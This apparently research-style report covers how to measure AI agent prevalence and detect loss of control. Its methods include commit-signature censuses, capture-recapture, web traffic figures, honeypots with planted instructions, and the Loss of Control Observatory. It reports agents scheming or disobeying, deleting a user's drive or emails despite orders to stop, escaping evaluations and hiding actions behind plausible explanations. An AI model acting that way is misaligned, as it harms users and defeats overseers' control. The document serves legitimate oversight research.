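#### Agents it cannot trace

The protocol can't trace an agent whose operator runs the model on their own hardware, because no provider has a log to search. It also relies on providers being honest and logging each call with the account that made it, though some let business customers turn logging off. An operator who switches between providers could leave only part of the canary in each provider's logs.

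An agent that has already finished its work can't read a new canary, but any long, unusual passage it read earlier can serve as an exact code if the provider still has the log. Victims should keep the full text of their messages to an agent, with times to the second and the time zone. Website owners can do the same with the pages they served to it.

Only an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, could request a search, so a researcher would have to pass the evidence to one. Even a correct match identifies only an account, which is level 4 on the scale. The account may belong to a company that resells access to the model, or to someone whose key the operator stole. Or the customer may have set up a harmless agent that later obeyed instructions somebody else hid in a web page.

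## Estimating how many agents there are

To estimate how common agents are, an observer must infer the total number from those a detector found, but doesn't need to trace their operators. Public code is the best place to try this, because anyone can read an open project's history and many coding agents sign their work.

### What to count

Developers record each change to a project as a commit. They can propose a batch of commits to the project's owners in a pull request.

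Suppose 100 developers each have one account and one project. Ninety-nine of them make ten commits each by hand, while the last runs three agents that make 300 commits in total. Agents are then active in 1% of accounts and 1% of projects, but they make 23% of the commits. The last developer might instead submit the agents' work as ten pull requests and use squash merging, which turns each pull request into a single commit. The projects' histories would then contain 1,000 commits, and the agents' share would drop to 1%, even though the agents had done the same work.

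You can't tell from any of these percentages that there are three agents. Counting registrations doesn't give the number of agents either, since the 1.5 million registrations on Moltbook were not 1.5 million running agents. The right unit depends on the question. A maintainer worried about reviewing AI-written code needs to know its share of pull requests. A policymaker asking how many organisations use agents needs a count of operators, which is rarely available from public code.

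### Four traces in 180 million repositories

A repository holds a project's files and their history. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million of them, on GitHub and other hosts, for four kinds of trace:

- **Bot account:** the agent commits under its own name and email address.
- **Message signature:** the commit message credits the agent, for example by naming Claude as co-author.
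- **Name suffix:** developers who use Aider, an open-source agent, may commit under names such as "Jane Smith (aider)".
- **Settings file:** the project contains a file written for an agent, such as CLAUDE.md, even if no commit mentions the agent.

In a snapshot from October 2025, they found 850,157 commits from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Only 28,154 of these, or 3.3%, came from its bot account. Nearly all the others could be identified only by a signature in the commit message. An observer who searched only for bot accounts would have ranked Claude Code fifth among coding agents instead of second.

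Khosravani and Mockus also checked samples of the matches by hand, 495 in total by their count:

| Trace | Precision, October 2025 | Precision, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bot account | 100% | 100% |
| Message signature | 75.0% | 90.5% |
| Name suffix | 78.9% | 86.8% |
| Settings file | – | 92.0% |

The reported lower bound of 850,157 commits holds only if few of the matches are wrong. The 75% precision for message signatures comes from 80 commits pooled across several agents, so Claude Code's own precision could be higher. If it was also 75%, about 211,000 of the matches would be false, leaving about 639,000 real ones.

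A small change to a search pattern can also greatly change the number of matches. The original pattern for Replit, another coding tool, matched four commits in the October 2025 snapshot. After the researchers added a second phrase that Replit uses in its messages, the pattern matched 312,705. The name-suffix search overcounted because some of its matches were people called Claude.

Settings files are weaker evidence because a project can contain one and never use the agent. In the April 2026 snapshot, 21,078 projects had a settings file for Claude, and 63.6% of those also had commits with Claude's name on them. The paper also gives a much larger figure of 888,177 for these files, but it counts separate files and edited versions, so it is a poor measure of how many projects use Claude.

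### Why pull requests and commits show different agents

Khosravani and Mockus compared their results with AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 pull requests from five coding agents. The two sources rank the agents very differently:

| Agent | Pull requests in AIDev | Commits found |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
| GitHub Copilot | 50,447 | 1,127,201 |
| Cursor | 32,941 | 0 |
| Devin | 29,744 | 215,998 |
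| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |

The researchers attribute the difference to how people use the agents. Codex and Cursor often work in the cloud and submit pull requests, and squash merging then replaces their commits with a new one that doesn't name the agent. Claude Code commits directly and includes its name in the commits.

Squash merging is probably not the whole explanation for Codex. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) describes Codex as an agent that leaves marks in pull requests but not in commits. If so, a search of commit messages would miss Codex's work no matter how the owners merged it.

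The table also compares different periods, since AIDev stops in July 2025 and the commits continue into November. For the months that both sources cover, Khosravani and Mockus found Claude Code commits in 7,102 projects, while AIDev had Claude Code pull requests in 1,915. The pull requests missed 79% of the 7,102 projects, so about 1,490 appear in both sources, which is 78% of AIDev's list. The Codex lists, however, barely overlap, since the commit search found only 37 of AIDev's 84,704 projects.

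The choice of source also affects what agents appear to do. New features made up 45% of Devin's pull requests that stated a type of change, but only 21% of its commits. Bug fixes made up 27% of those pull requests and 46% of the commits. A researcher with only one of these sources could reach the wrong conclusion about what people use Devin for.

### Why published shares differ so much

*Who's Writing Open Source Code?*, by the analyst firm RedMonk, examined about 24,000 commits to 15 important projects. It found that less than 1% of commits in the first half of 2026 had a clear AI marker, meaning a known agent as author or an AI tool as co-author. RedMonk presented this figure as a minimum. The sample favoured projects written in C, and two projects supplied 73% of the marked commits.

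A much larger scan in August 2026 covered 5,682 GitHub repositories behind widely used software packages. There, the share of commits that declared AI involvement rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026. The scan included more kinds of marker than RedMonk's, but most of the difference came from the choice of projects, as these results for the first half of 2026 show:

| Projects | RedMonk's two markers | All markers |
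|---|---|---|
| RedMonk's 15 | 0.54% | 1.05% |
| Widely used packages | 3.57% | 4.13% |

Almost all the rise in the larger scan came from commits that credited an AI tool with helping. The share of commits with an agent as author was 0.40% in the first month and 0.41% in the last. More developers may have started using AI, or they may have switched to tools that sign commits by default, as RedMonk points out. The increase is therefore weak evidence that more agents were working without close supervision.

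Counting projects gives higher figures. Robbes and colleagues examined 128,018 GitHub projects, each with at least 10 stars, 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code. By February 2026, 12.08% had files for coding agents or had told their version control software to ignore such files. Another 12,951 projects had no such files but did have AI-marked commits or pull requests, which brought the total to 28,418 projects, or 22.20%. A project counted if it had even one trace since January 2025, so the share of commits could be much lower. In the August 2026 scan, for instance, 15.4% of active repositories had a declared AI commit in July.

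When one matching commit is enough to count a project as an adopter, even a rare false match can matter. If a search wrongly flags one human commit in 10,000, a project with 1,000 human commits has about a 10% chance of being counted by mistake.

Robbes and colleagues checked about 400 commits, 400 files and 400 pull requests and found very few clear errors, including 8 false matches among the commits. But they drew these samples from projects that had both kinds of trace. The error rate could be higher in the 12,951 projects with no agent files, where no other evidence could contradict a wrong match.

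The choice of denominator can also skew an estimate. Khosravani and Mockus report that AI-marked commits reached 6.7% of non-bot commits in March 2026, but they include only projects with at least one AI-marked commit. The share across all projects would be lower.

Dividing Khosravani and Mockus's count of AI-marked commits by GitHub's own total gives a meaningless percentage, because their collection doesn't contain everything on GitHub. They found a little over 320,000 such commits a month at the peak. Daring Fireball's *Commits on GitHub Are Up 14× Year-Over-Year* (2026) quotes GitHub's chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, who put the total at 1 billion commits in 2025 and 275 million a week by April 2026. The peak count would be about 0.03% of the April rate. Agents may well have caused the surge in GitHub's total, but the total alone can't show who or what made the commits.

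### A classifier for unsigned work

A classifier could in principle find agents that don't sign their work. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, 2026) trained one on 33,580 pull requests from the five agents in AIDev, using 41 features of the code, the commit messages and the pull requests, such as whether commit messages ran over several lines. The classifier told the five agents apart with an average F1 of 97.2%.

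That average weights each agent by its number of pull requests, and Codex supplied 65% of them. For Claude Code, recall was only 57% and F1 was 0.67. If all five agents counted equally, the average would be about 0.89.

A more serious problem for estimating prevalence is that the classifier has no label for people, because every pull request in its training data came from an agent. Ghaleb suggests using it to detect undisclosed AI work, but didn't test it on any. A researcher could train it to separate people from agents by adding pull requests from before 2021, when people must have written nearly all of them. The researcher would still need to check its error rates on recent human work, because people's habits may have changed.

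### Correcting for a detector's errors

Once an observer knows a detector's error rates, the flagged share can be turned into an estimate of the true one. The calculation uses specificity, which is one minus the false positive rate. The detector flags some of the agents and some of the people:

flagged share = true share × recall + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity).

Rearranging this gives

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1).

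The earlier calculation for social media bots used a known base rate to work out the precision, but here we need to estimate the base rate.

Suppose a detector flags 10% of visits to a website and has 80% recall. The estimate depends heavily on its specificity:

| Specificity | Estimated true share |
|---|---|
| 99% | 11.4% |
| 97% | 9.1% |
| 95% | 6.7% |
| 90% | 0% |

With 10,000 visits and 95% specificity, the estimate is 667 agents. The detector would flag 533 of them, plus 467 of the 9,333 people, for a total of 1,000. With 90% specificity, false alarms alone could explain every flag. If specificity were lower than that, the formula would give a negative share of agents, which would indicate that the error rates don't apply to these visitors.

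The observer therefore needs a large sample of known people. If a detector wrongly flags 5 out of 100 people, its specificity could plausibly be between about 89% and 98%, so the true share of agents could be between zero and about 10%. If it wrongly flags 100 out of 2,000, the range for the share narrows to roughly 5% to 8%. Both ranges for the share are based on a recall of exactly 80%, and uncertainty about recall would widen them.

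For signed commits, the main uncertainty is recall. Few human commits contain an AI signature, but nobody knows how many AI-assisted commits lack one. In July 2026, 5.32% of commits to widely used packages declared AI involvement. If half of AI-assisted commits declared it, the true share would be about 11%, and if only one in five did, about 27%. A researcher could narrow this range by choosing unmarked commits at random and asking the developers whether they had used an agent, though some might not answer honestly.

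### Estimating what every search missed

Capture-recapture, a method that ecologists use to count animals, can estimate missed cases without a known recall. To count the fish in a lake, a researcher catches some, marks them and puts them back. If a quarter of a second catch have marks, the first catch probably contained about a quarter of all the fish. With two lists of detected cases, the estimate is

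total = (cases on list A × cases on list B) / cases on both lists.

The repository census provides two such lists for Claude Code. The bot-account search found 28,154 commits, and 21,971 of those also had a message signature. Given the combined total of 850,157, the signature search must have found about 843,974. The estimate is therefore

28,154 × 843,974 / 21,971 ≈ 1.08 million commits,

of which about 231,000 escaped both searches.

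The estimate assumes that because the signature search found 78% of the bot-account commits, it also found 78% of all the others. This works only if having one trace makes the other neither more nor less likely, which is doubtful because Claude Code's settings affect both. If the true total was 2 million, 78% of bot-account commits would have a signature, compared with 42% of all commits. That gap is quite possible, because an operator who lets the agent commit under its own name has little reason to hide its signature. The estimate of 1.08 million would then be far too low.

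Some commits cannot appear on either list. Robbes and colleagues note that Claude Code has a setting that turns off its traces in commits. Suppose agents make 1,000 commits, 400 of them with traces turned off. Two independent searches each find half of the other 600, and 150 commits appear on both lists. The formula gives 300 × 300 / 150 = 600, which correctly counts the commits that could be found but omits the other 400.

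Correcting for false matches lowers the estimate. If a quarter of the signature matches were wrong, the list would contain about 633,000 real commits and the estimate would fall to about 811,000, which is less than the number the searches found. A plausible change in one assumption can therefore move the estimate by a quarter of a million, which makes any single figure hard to justify.

Robbes and colleagues use the same logic for their high estimate. They found agent files in 15,467 projects and AI-marked commits or pull requests in 22,391, and 9,440 projects had both. The formula gives about 36,687 projects, or 28.66%. They assume that AI-marked commits and pull requests reveal 61% of adopters, whether or not a project has agent files, and they call the result "a very rough approximation".

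The study's own data suggest the estimate may be too low. Commit traces appeared in 64.5% of projects with visible agent files, but in about 44% of those that only had instructions to ignore such files. Projects that keep their agent files private therefore seem less likely to leave commit traces. If the 44% rate also applied to projects with no sign of agent files, the estimate would rise to about 35%.

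A third list can help show whether certain traces tend to occur together. But agents that never leave a trace won't appear on any list, so a report should give the confirmed count and treat a capture-recapture estimate as one scenario.

### Claims about web traffic

Nobody can search the whole web the way researchers search public code, so most figures for web traffic come from security companies that see only their customers' websites. In June 2026, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, announced that bot traffic had passed human traffic "for the first time in the Internet's history" and attributed this to the growth of agentic traffic. According to Hello Partner's *Bots have now surpassed human traffic online says Cloudflare CEO* (2026), bots made 57.2% of requests for HTML, the code of web pages.

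Cloudflare's own earlier figures contradict the claim that this was a first. Cloudflare (2025) divided the year's HTML requests into those from people, AI bots, Googlebot and other bots. PPC Land's *AI crawlers now consume 4.2% of web traffic* reports that people made 43.5% and other bots 47.9%. Googlebot made 4.5% and AI bots 4.2%, so bots made about 57% of requests in 2025, almost the same share as in June 2026. The two sets of figures may be based on different ways of classifying visitors, but they give no clear evidence of a historic change.

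Most of these bots were not AI agents. They included search engines and ordinary scrapers, and most of the AI bots' requests were to collect training data. Cloudflare reports that requests chatbots make to answer users' questions grew more than 15-fold during 2025, but from a low level. At the peak, crawling for training data was 32 times as large as this traffic.

The number of requests is also a poor guide to the number of agents. In IBM's *The web's top user?*, the researcher Sandi Besen notes that a research agent may run about 20 searches for a question that a person would look up once. A rise in requests could therefore come from the same number of people using AI for more of their searches. Agent requests may also be undercounted, because a detector that fails to recognise an agent in a user's own browser will count its requests as human.

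Other companies give different dates for when bots overtook people. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*, reports that Thales, a French technology group, put the share of bots at 53% in 2026 and said they had overtaken people in 2023. Osmonbekov also quotes an analyst who explains that no provider can see activity across the entire web.

#### Where the 7,851% came from

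The same *Fortune* article, published in July 2026, repeats the figure that traffic from AI agents grew by 7,851% in a year. The figure comes from *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report*, announced on 26 March by HUMAN Security (2026), which sells protection against bots and fraud.

Growth of 7,851% means agent traffic became about 80 times as large. HUMAN Security explains that this growth started from "a very low base", a caveat missing from the *Fortune* article. In December 2025, agents still made up only 1.7% of AI-driven traffic. Crawlers that collect training data made up 74%, and scrapers that fetch current information made up 24%.

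The 1.7% is a share of AI-driven traffic, but it is easy to misread as a share of all traffic. MediaPost's *Human Traffic Slows, Automation Grows 8 Times Faster* (2026) quotes a HUMAN Security spokesman as saying that about 2% of the online traffic the company observed came from agents. If he meant the figure in the report, the denominator had changed from AI-driven traffic to all traffic. If AI-driven traffic was 4.2% of the total, as AI bots were in Cloudflare's figures, agents would have made up about 0.07% of all traffic. This is only a rough estimate, because it combines figures from two companies with different customers and definitions.

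| Figure | Source and period | What it counts | Out of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57.2% | Cloudflare, June 2026 | All bots | HTML requests to its customers' websites |
| 4.2% | Cloudflare, 2025 | AI bots, without Googlebot | HTML requests to its customers' websites |
| 1.7% | HUMAN Security, December 2025 | Agents and agentic browsers | AI-driven traffic to its customers |
| 7,851% | HUMAN Security, 2025 | Growth in agent traffic | Agent traffic in 2024 |

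HUMAN Security has around 1,200 customers, according to *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026). More than 95% of the AI-driven traffic it saw went to retail, media and travel companies. Agents may visit those kinds of websites more often, but the pattern could also reflect which companies buy HUMAN Security's products.

HUMAN Security classifies traffic partly by the names that visitors give, which it acknowledges can be false. If more agents declared themselves in 2025, or if the company got better at recognising them, measured agent traffic would have grown faster than real agent traffic. Rapid growth is still believable because several popular agents were new that year, but the exact percentage is of little use for estimating real growth.

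### What published tools reveal

Researchers can also study agents by looking at the tools that developers build for them. Many developers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software. An MCP server is a small program that offers an agent one or more tools, such as one for reading a calendar and another for adding an appointment.

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study for the UK AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers released between November 2024 and February 2026. A language model sorted them into tools that read information, tools that analyse it and tools that take action, such as sending an email or editing a file. Fourteen people checked samples of its labels and agreed with 81%.

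About two-thirds of the tools were for software development and other IT work. Tools that take action made up 36% of those published, but their share of downloads rose from 27% at the start to 65% in the final month. The increase came mainly from tools that let an agent control a browser or a whole computer.

Stein sometimes refers to downloads as "usage", but downloads count installations rather than actions. A company that sets up a new virtual machine every morning may download the same tool hundreds of times a year and barely use it. Another operator may download a tool once and have an agent call it thousands of times a day. Stein acknowledges that the downloads may mostly reflect what developers are trying out.

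The download figures also cover only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers, about one in five. They leave out tools that run on a provider's own computers, including the ready-made connections that many people use in chatbots. This omission probably overstates programmers' share of use. IT tools made up 90% of the downloads Stein counted, but 80% of the uses recorded on Smithery, a directory of MCP servers that also tracks remotely hosted tools.

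Published tools can still give early warning of what agents will be able to do. A developer released an unofficial MCP server for Google Calendar in December 2024, months before Anthropic and OpenAI added calendar tools to their chatbots. Payments may follow a similar course. The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary of the study, reports that the number of MCP servers able to make payments rose from 46 in January 2025 to more than 1,200 a year later. Many were for cryptocurrency, where an agent's mistake may be impossible to reverse. To count the payments agents have made through these servers, a researcher would need transaction records that link each payment to an agent.

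## Searching public sources for agents acting outside human control

Agents that have escaped human control, if any exist, are much rarer than agents in ordinary use. With such a low base rate, even an accurate detector would raise mostly false alarms, as with social media bots.

"Loss of control" can mean anything from a chatbot that gets around one safeguard to an agent that nobody can shut down. Bollinger and colleagues, who planned such a search in June 2026, treat loss of control as a matter of degree. They leave out agents that people deliberately use to cause harm.

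### Two scenarios and twelve traces

The researchers reviewed the literature and interviewed 14 experts in fields such as AI security, cybersecurity and open-source investigation. They describe two scenarios. In one, an agent escapes from its developer and gathers computing power or money, or copies itself. In the other, an organisation gives an agent legitimate access, and the agent gradually starts making decisions that nobody intended. Their example is a defence ministry's supply system that reroutes goods based on its own threat assessments and gives plausible explanations when questioned.

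They rate twelve traces by how feasible each is to detect and how much it would reveal:

| Trace | Feasibility | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts that users post | High | High |
| Far more work than the task needs, or great skill applied to a trivial goal | High | High |
| Network traffic to model providers | Medium | High |
| Plausible explanations that hide what the agent did | Medium | High |
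| Unexpected outside connections or copies | Low, or high with regulatory access | High |
| Procurement, budget and regulatory records | High | Medium |
| Public code and leaked keys | High | Medium |
| Incident databases | High | Medium |
| Software vendors' security records | Medium | Medium |
| Habits in setting up servers, such as favourite domain names | Medium | Medium |
| Odd decisions, such as carrying out every stage of an attack alone | Medium | Medium |
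| Activity without human pauses | Medium | Low |

They also sort traces into three tiers of access. Anyone can search open traces, such as public code and incident databases. Semi-open traces require access to a platform or a network. Closed traces, such as a provider's logs, require inside access or a legal order.

The ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and the researchers knew of no confirmed case to test them on. Possible test cases came that summer, when agents broke out of evaluations and reached real systems (Verma, 2026, *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*).

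### Doing too much and never sleeping

All three experts interviewed about behaviour thought an agent's output was the most reliable clue. One said that a human attacker might disguise a single function, whereas an AI agent would disguise the whole codebase. People usually stop when they have done enough, because extra work takes time and effort. The experts were also suspicious of mismatches, such as when an attacker uses a technique worthy of a state intelligence service on a target with almost no defences.

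This reasoning works for a person who does everything by hand, but a person with an AI tool can request the same excess in one sentence. The excess is therefore better evidence that software did the work than that no human was in control.

An observer also needs to know what the agent was asked to do. If a coding agent rewrites 300 files in a public project, it may have done its job, because its operator wanted a new naming style throughout, or it may have gone badly wrong while correcting a spelling mistake. The request is usually on the operator's machine, where outside observers can't see it, so the "high" feasibility rating seems too optimistic.

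Round-the-clock activity gets the lowest value rating because an agent could easily imitate human hours. One expert noted that attackers already randomise their timing to avoid detection. Other interviewees were more positive about timing as a signal and mentioned an agent that worked on a code host for 56 hours without a break. They were probably referring to MJ Rathbun's 59-hour stretch.

Activity during normal hours proves nothing, because an agent could imitate a human schedule. Continuous activity is weak evidence that an agent is acting outside human control, since an agent doing exactly what its operator wants can also work through the night.

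### Which methods need no cooperation?

Bollinger and colleagues prioritize three methods: collecting transcripts, looking for unexpected connections or copies, and comparing an agent's explanations with its actions. They claim in their summary that none of these depends on cooperation from AI companies or national security agencies, but this is clear only for collecting transcripts.

For the second method, an observer can search public logs of website certificates and databases of past domain lookups. The observer can learn from these that a new server has appeared, but not that an AI agent set it up. The summary describes traffic to model providers as the most important part of this method, but that traffic is not public. According to the paper's introduction, tapping it would belong to a different kind of institution, with different legal powers. A later chapter compares the method to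 signals intelligence, the interception of communications.

The claim could still be literally true, since internet carriers could supply the data without the AI companies' help. But one interviewee thought voluntary sharing of safety data was "deeply unlikely", and the paper concludes that wider access would require regulation.

The third method requires both what the agent told its operator and a record of what it did. An outsider will normally have both only if the user posts them, so this method also depends on collecting transcripts.

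The paper's more modest conclusion, that open sources can reveal anomalies but can't detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence, is better supported. The researchers also suggest a test of the traffic method that would take little effort. According to the paper, British internet carriers already have to keep a year of records, so policymakers could check whether the law allows anonymous, aggregate analysis of them. The totals might reveal a surge in model use, but they probably couldn't isolate one runaway agent.

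### The Loss of Control Observatory

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, already collects transcripts through its Loss of Control Observatory. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes the observatory's prototype, which the UK AI Security Institute funded. The paper defines scheming as covertly pursuing goals that conflict with what users or developers want. Its count also includes "scheming-related" behaviour, such as openly disobeying an instruction.

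The prototype worked in four steps:

1. A program searched X for posts that mentioned AI, included a word suggesting either scheming or a reaction such as shock, and had an image or a link to a shared chat. It collected 3,391,950 posts from October 2025 to March 2026.
2. A cheap language model removed posts that were clearly irrelevant. Its instructions were to keep doubtful ones, and 183,420 remained.
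3. Claude Opus 4.6 read each remaining post and its images, then scored the evidence from 0 to 9. A score of 5 means that scheming or related behaviour is more plausible than a mundane explanation, but the evidence may be partial, the behaviour minor or the source doubtful. In all, 895 posts scored at least 5.
4. The researchers merged posts about the same event, leaving 698 incidents.

The 183,420 "transcripts" mentioned in the abstract are better described as posts that passed a deliberately lenient filter. Bollinger and colleagues also call them transcripts, repeating the abstract's term.

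The total also depends heavily on the cut-off. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5. Raising the cut-off to 6 would have left 182 incidents, and raising it to 7 would have left 30. Only the MJ Rathbun case scored 8, and no incident scored 9.

#### How accurate is the scoring?

The researchers tested nine language models on 52 posts that two experts had also scored. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and gives more weight to large disagreements. A value of 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.70 between the two experts and 0.77 between Claude and the experts' consensus.

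This doesn't show that Claude is a better judge than the experts. The consensus was usually the average of the two experts' scores, and averaging evens out individual errors, which makes the consensus easier to agree with. In addition, the researchers chose Claude because it did best on these same posts, so its result may be partly luck.

More importantly, 52 hand-picked posts can't show how often Claude wrongly gives an ordinary post a score of 5. If it did so once in every 1,000 posts, about 183 of the 895 reports would be false. At one in 400, more than half would be. The researchers could measure precision directly by asking experts to investigate a random sample of the 698 incidents and contacting the people who posted them.

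#### Fakes, missing context and who posts

Anyone can doctor a screenshot. Claude was told to mark down jokes, promotions and implausible evidence, which should remove careless fakes but not convincing ones. Links to shared chats are harder to forge, but they don't cover agents that work outside a chat window.

A genuine screenshot can also leave out earlier instructions or the cause of a mistake. In one reported case, a user asked Google's Antigravity coding tool to clear a cache, and it deleted everything on the user's D: drive. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that misunderstood instructions could explain some of the most harmful incidents. Several other reports rely on confessions by the agents themselves. One agent "admitted" to a "control bias" after its user confronted it. Chatbots often agree with accusations, so these confessions are weak evidence of what caused the behaviour.

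The sample includes only incidents that someone noticed, was free to share and chose to post on X. The researchers think X overrepresents technology professionals and that confidentiality keeps many companies' incidents private. They conclude that the true number of incidents is almost certainly higher. That may well be right, but many of the 698 incidents could be ordinary errors.

#### What the increase means

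The monthly count of reported incidents grew 4.9-fold, from 65 to 319, while the number of posts that passed the first filter grew only 1.7-fold. The researchers' statistical tests indicate that the rise in incidents is very unlikely to be random, and the slower growth in posts suggests that more talk about the subject doesn't fully explain it.

But nobody knows how many agents were running. If people used agents five times as much by the end of the period, incidents could have risen fivefold with no change in the agents' behaviour. OpenClaw and several more capable models came out during those months. Users may also have started posting better evidence.

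The same uncertainty applies to later figures. Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) gives 306 incidents for July 2026, up from 158 in June, and 1,664 recorded in 2026. The Observatory still relied on user reports from X, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). News that summer about agents escaping from tests may have encouraged more people to post. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reports that the Observatory has called on AI companies to monitor and disclose serious incidents. Calculating incident rates would also require companies to disclose how much people use their agents.

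### What incident databases count

Other public collections produce very different totals, mostly because they count different things:

| Collection | Size | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor | About 18,712 incidents and hazards | AI harms and risks in news articles |
| AI Incident Database | Incident numbers up to at least 1697 | Harms involving many kinds of AI |
| Loss of Control Observatory | 698 incidents in its first five months of data | Posts on X that scored at least 5 |
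| *Documented AI Agent Incidents* | 44 incidents | Agents that clearly acted against a user's intention |

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, notes on its AI incident monitor that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. It defines incidents broadly, and the monitor includes about 850 job cuts at Qantas, with an explanation marked as AI-generated. Incident 1697 in the AI Incident Database concerns a police officer who used a licence-plate reader to track a woman he was seeing. Because both sources include cases like these, neither one's total can be used as a count of agents acting outside human control.

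Entry dates can mislead too. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) covers 109 incident numbers that the AI Incident Database added between February and April 2026, but some of the events happened earlier. A graph of new entries over time would therefore partly reflect when editors added them.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents* is much closer to what an observer needs. It scores each case on how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and what it did to hide this. In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent did both to some degree. The catalogue is useful for studying how agents misbehave, but 44 cases collected from various sources can't show how often they do.

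Databases that rely on news reports also inherit journalists' choices and mistakes. Ars Technica, for example, withdrew an article about the MJ Rathbun case because it contained quotations made up by AI. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of their incidents. They attribute this to a bias towards newsworthy harm, though the database may also have left out cases too doubtful to include.

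Reports from the public matter most for agents that run on their operators' own hardware, because no provider has a log of their activity. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) calls for independent reporting that covers such agents, and cites a University of Toronto demonstration in which publicly available models powered a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread.

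Public counts may miss most cases, even for agents that use a model provider. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour.

### Decoys for AI attackers

Victims of a cyberattack may never learn whether AI was involved. One interviewee told Bollinger and colleagues that corporate security teams don't record this, because they can stop an attack without knowing it. A researcher can gather the evidence with a decoy server, or honeypot, which looks like a poorly protected computer. It has no legitimate users, so almost anyone who tries to log in is an intruder.

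Suppose an intruder requests a list of files from the decoy. The decoy returns the list with an instruction to enter a particular harmless word. A conventional script carries on with its fixed commands, but a language model may follow the instruction. A curious person might follow it too, so the decoy also measures the response time. A correct answer within a second or two suggests a language model, because a person needs several seconds to read the instruction and type the word.

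Reworr and Volkov of Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, combined these two tests in *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2024). In a trial of about three months, they recorded roughly 8.1 million attack attempts and eight possible AI agents. A single script can make thousands of attempts, so these figures don't show what share of attackers used AI. The trial took place when models were far less capable, so it's a poor guide to how common AI attackers are now.

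Decoys miss agents that ignore planted instructions, and slow models can look like people. Decoys can also raise false alarms, for example when a script automatically repeats any text it receives. To reduce false alarms, a researcher can ask each visitor to solve a different small puzzle and test the decoy on known agents, scripts and people. The more recent decoys by Pasquini and colleagues can also help identify an agent's harness and model, but their accuracy figures come from agents the researchers ran themselves and don't measure how many real attackers use AI.

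Decoys can help measure how many attacks involve language models. But an AI agent that breaks into a decoy may be following a criminal's instructions, so the break-in is not evidence that anyone has lost control of the agent.

### From a public alert to a confirmed case

Bollinger and colleagues list four possible explanations for a suspicious pattern. The agent may be pursuing a goal nobody intended, a person may have taken it over, it may be working normally in unusual conditions, or someone may have staged the episode for publicity. Companies can benefit from dramatic stories about their products, so the researchers recommend treating unverified reports as leads and looking for independent technical evidence.

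An observer may still need to warn people before the explanation is clear. A useful alert could look like this invented example:

> This report is unconfirmed. Between 02:10 and 02:50 UTC on 3 May, an account that describes itself as an AI agent copied the same program into 14 public code projects. Three project owners had already asked it to stop. Archived copies of the pages are attached. We don't know who runs the account or what instructions it had. A person may have ordered the copying, or the agent may not have read the owners' messages. We found this account by checking 20,000 accounts for repeated copying. At 04:00 we contacted the account and the code host, which can check who has logged in, but neither has replied. We will give our next update at 12:00 UTC.

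Exact times in an alert let the provider search its logs, and archived pages let others check the evidence. The number of accounts searched matters because a search of 20,000 accounts will turn up some strange behaviour by chance. The alert should leave out private individuals' names and any details that would help someone repeat an attack.

Confirmation means proving several claims, each with its own evidence:

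| Claim | What would confirm it |
|---|---|
| The event happened | Original records from the affected website or computer |
| An AI agent did it | Harness or provider logs that match the times and actions in the public record |
| Nobody ordered it | The agent's full instructions and messages, from a copy the operator could not have edited |
| People had lost control | Records showing that attempts to stop the agent or remove its access failed |

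Someone independent of the operator and the provider should examine these records. If a person claims to run the agent, the observer also needs proof. Shambaugh asked anyone who claimed to run MJ Rathbun to send him a unique key, then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This would show that the person controlled the account when the key appeared, but not that they controlled it when the agent published its article.

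The last claim in the table should also specify the period it covers. In one of the Observatory's incidents, an OpenClaw agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop. If the logs confirmed this and the user later regained control, an accurate report would describe a temporary loss of control over one inbox.

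## Comparing outside findings with provider logs and platform records

Outside findings are hard to check because the records that could confirm them are usually private, but in a few cases from 2026, some of those records became public. The fairest comparisons use conclusions that outsiders wrote down before they saw the records, since clues are easy to reinterpret once you know the answer.

### Moltbook's member database

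In January 2026, the forum Moltbook advertised 1.5 million registered agents. Readers could see the agents' posts but not the registration records. The security company Wiz later got into the forum's database, as it describes in *Hacking Moltbook*.

Wiz found a database key in the code that Moltbook sent to every visitor's browser. Such a key does no harm if the database limits what its holder can do, but Moltbook had not set those limits, so anyone with the key could read the agents' access tokens and private messages and their owners' email addresses.

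Moltbook's database listed about 17,000 owners, or one for every 88 agents. A short script could register millions of agents, and the platform had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script.

The owner records made the advertised total look implausible, but public data could have done the same. Li counted about 56,000 agents that posted in the first two weeks and 18,651 X accounts listed as owners. That owner count is close to the database's 17,000, although the two counts cover different dates and the match may be partly luck.

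The average of 88 agents per owner can also mislead. If one owner had registered a million agents, the others would have averaged about 29 each. Wiz concludes that Moltbook was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". The ownership records are good evidence of fleets, but they don't show who decided what the agents posted, because the operators' instructions were not in the database.

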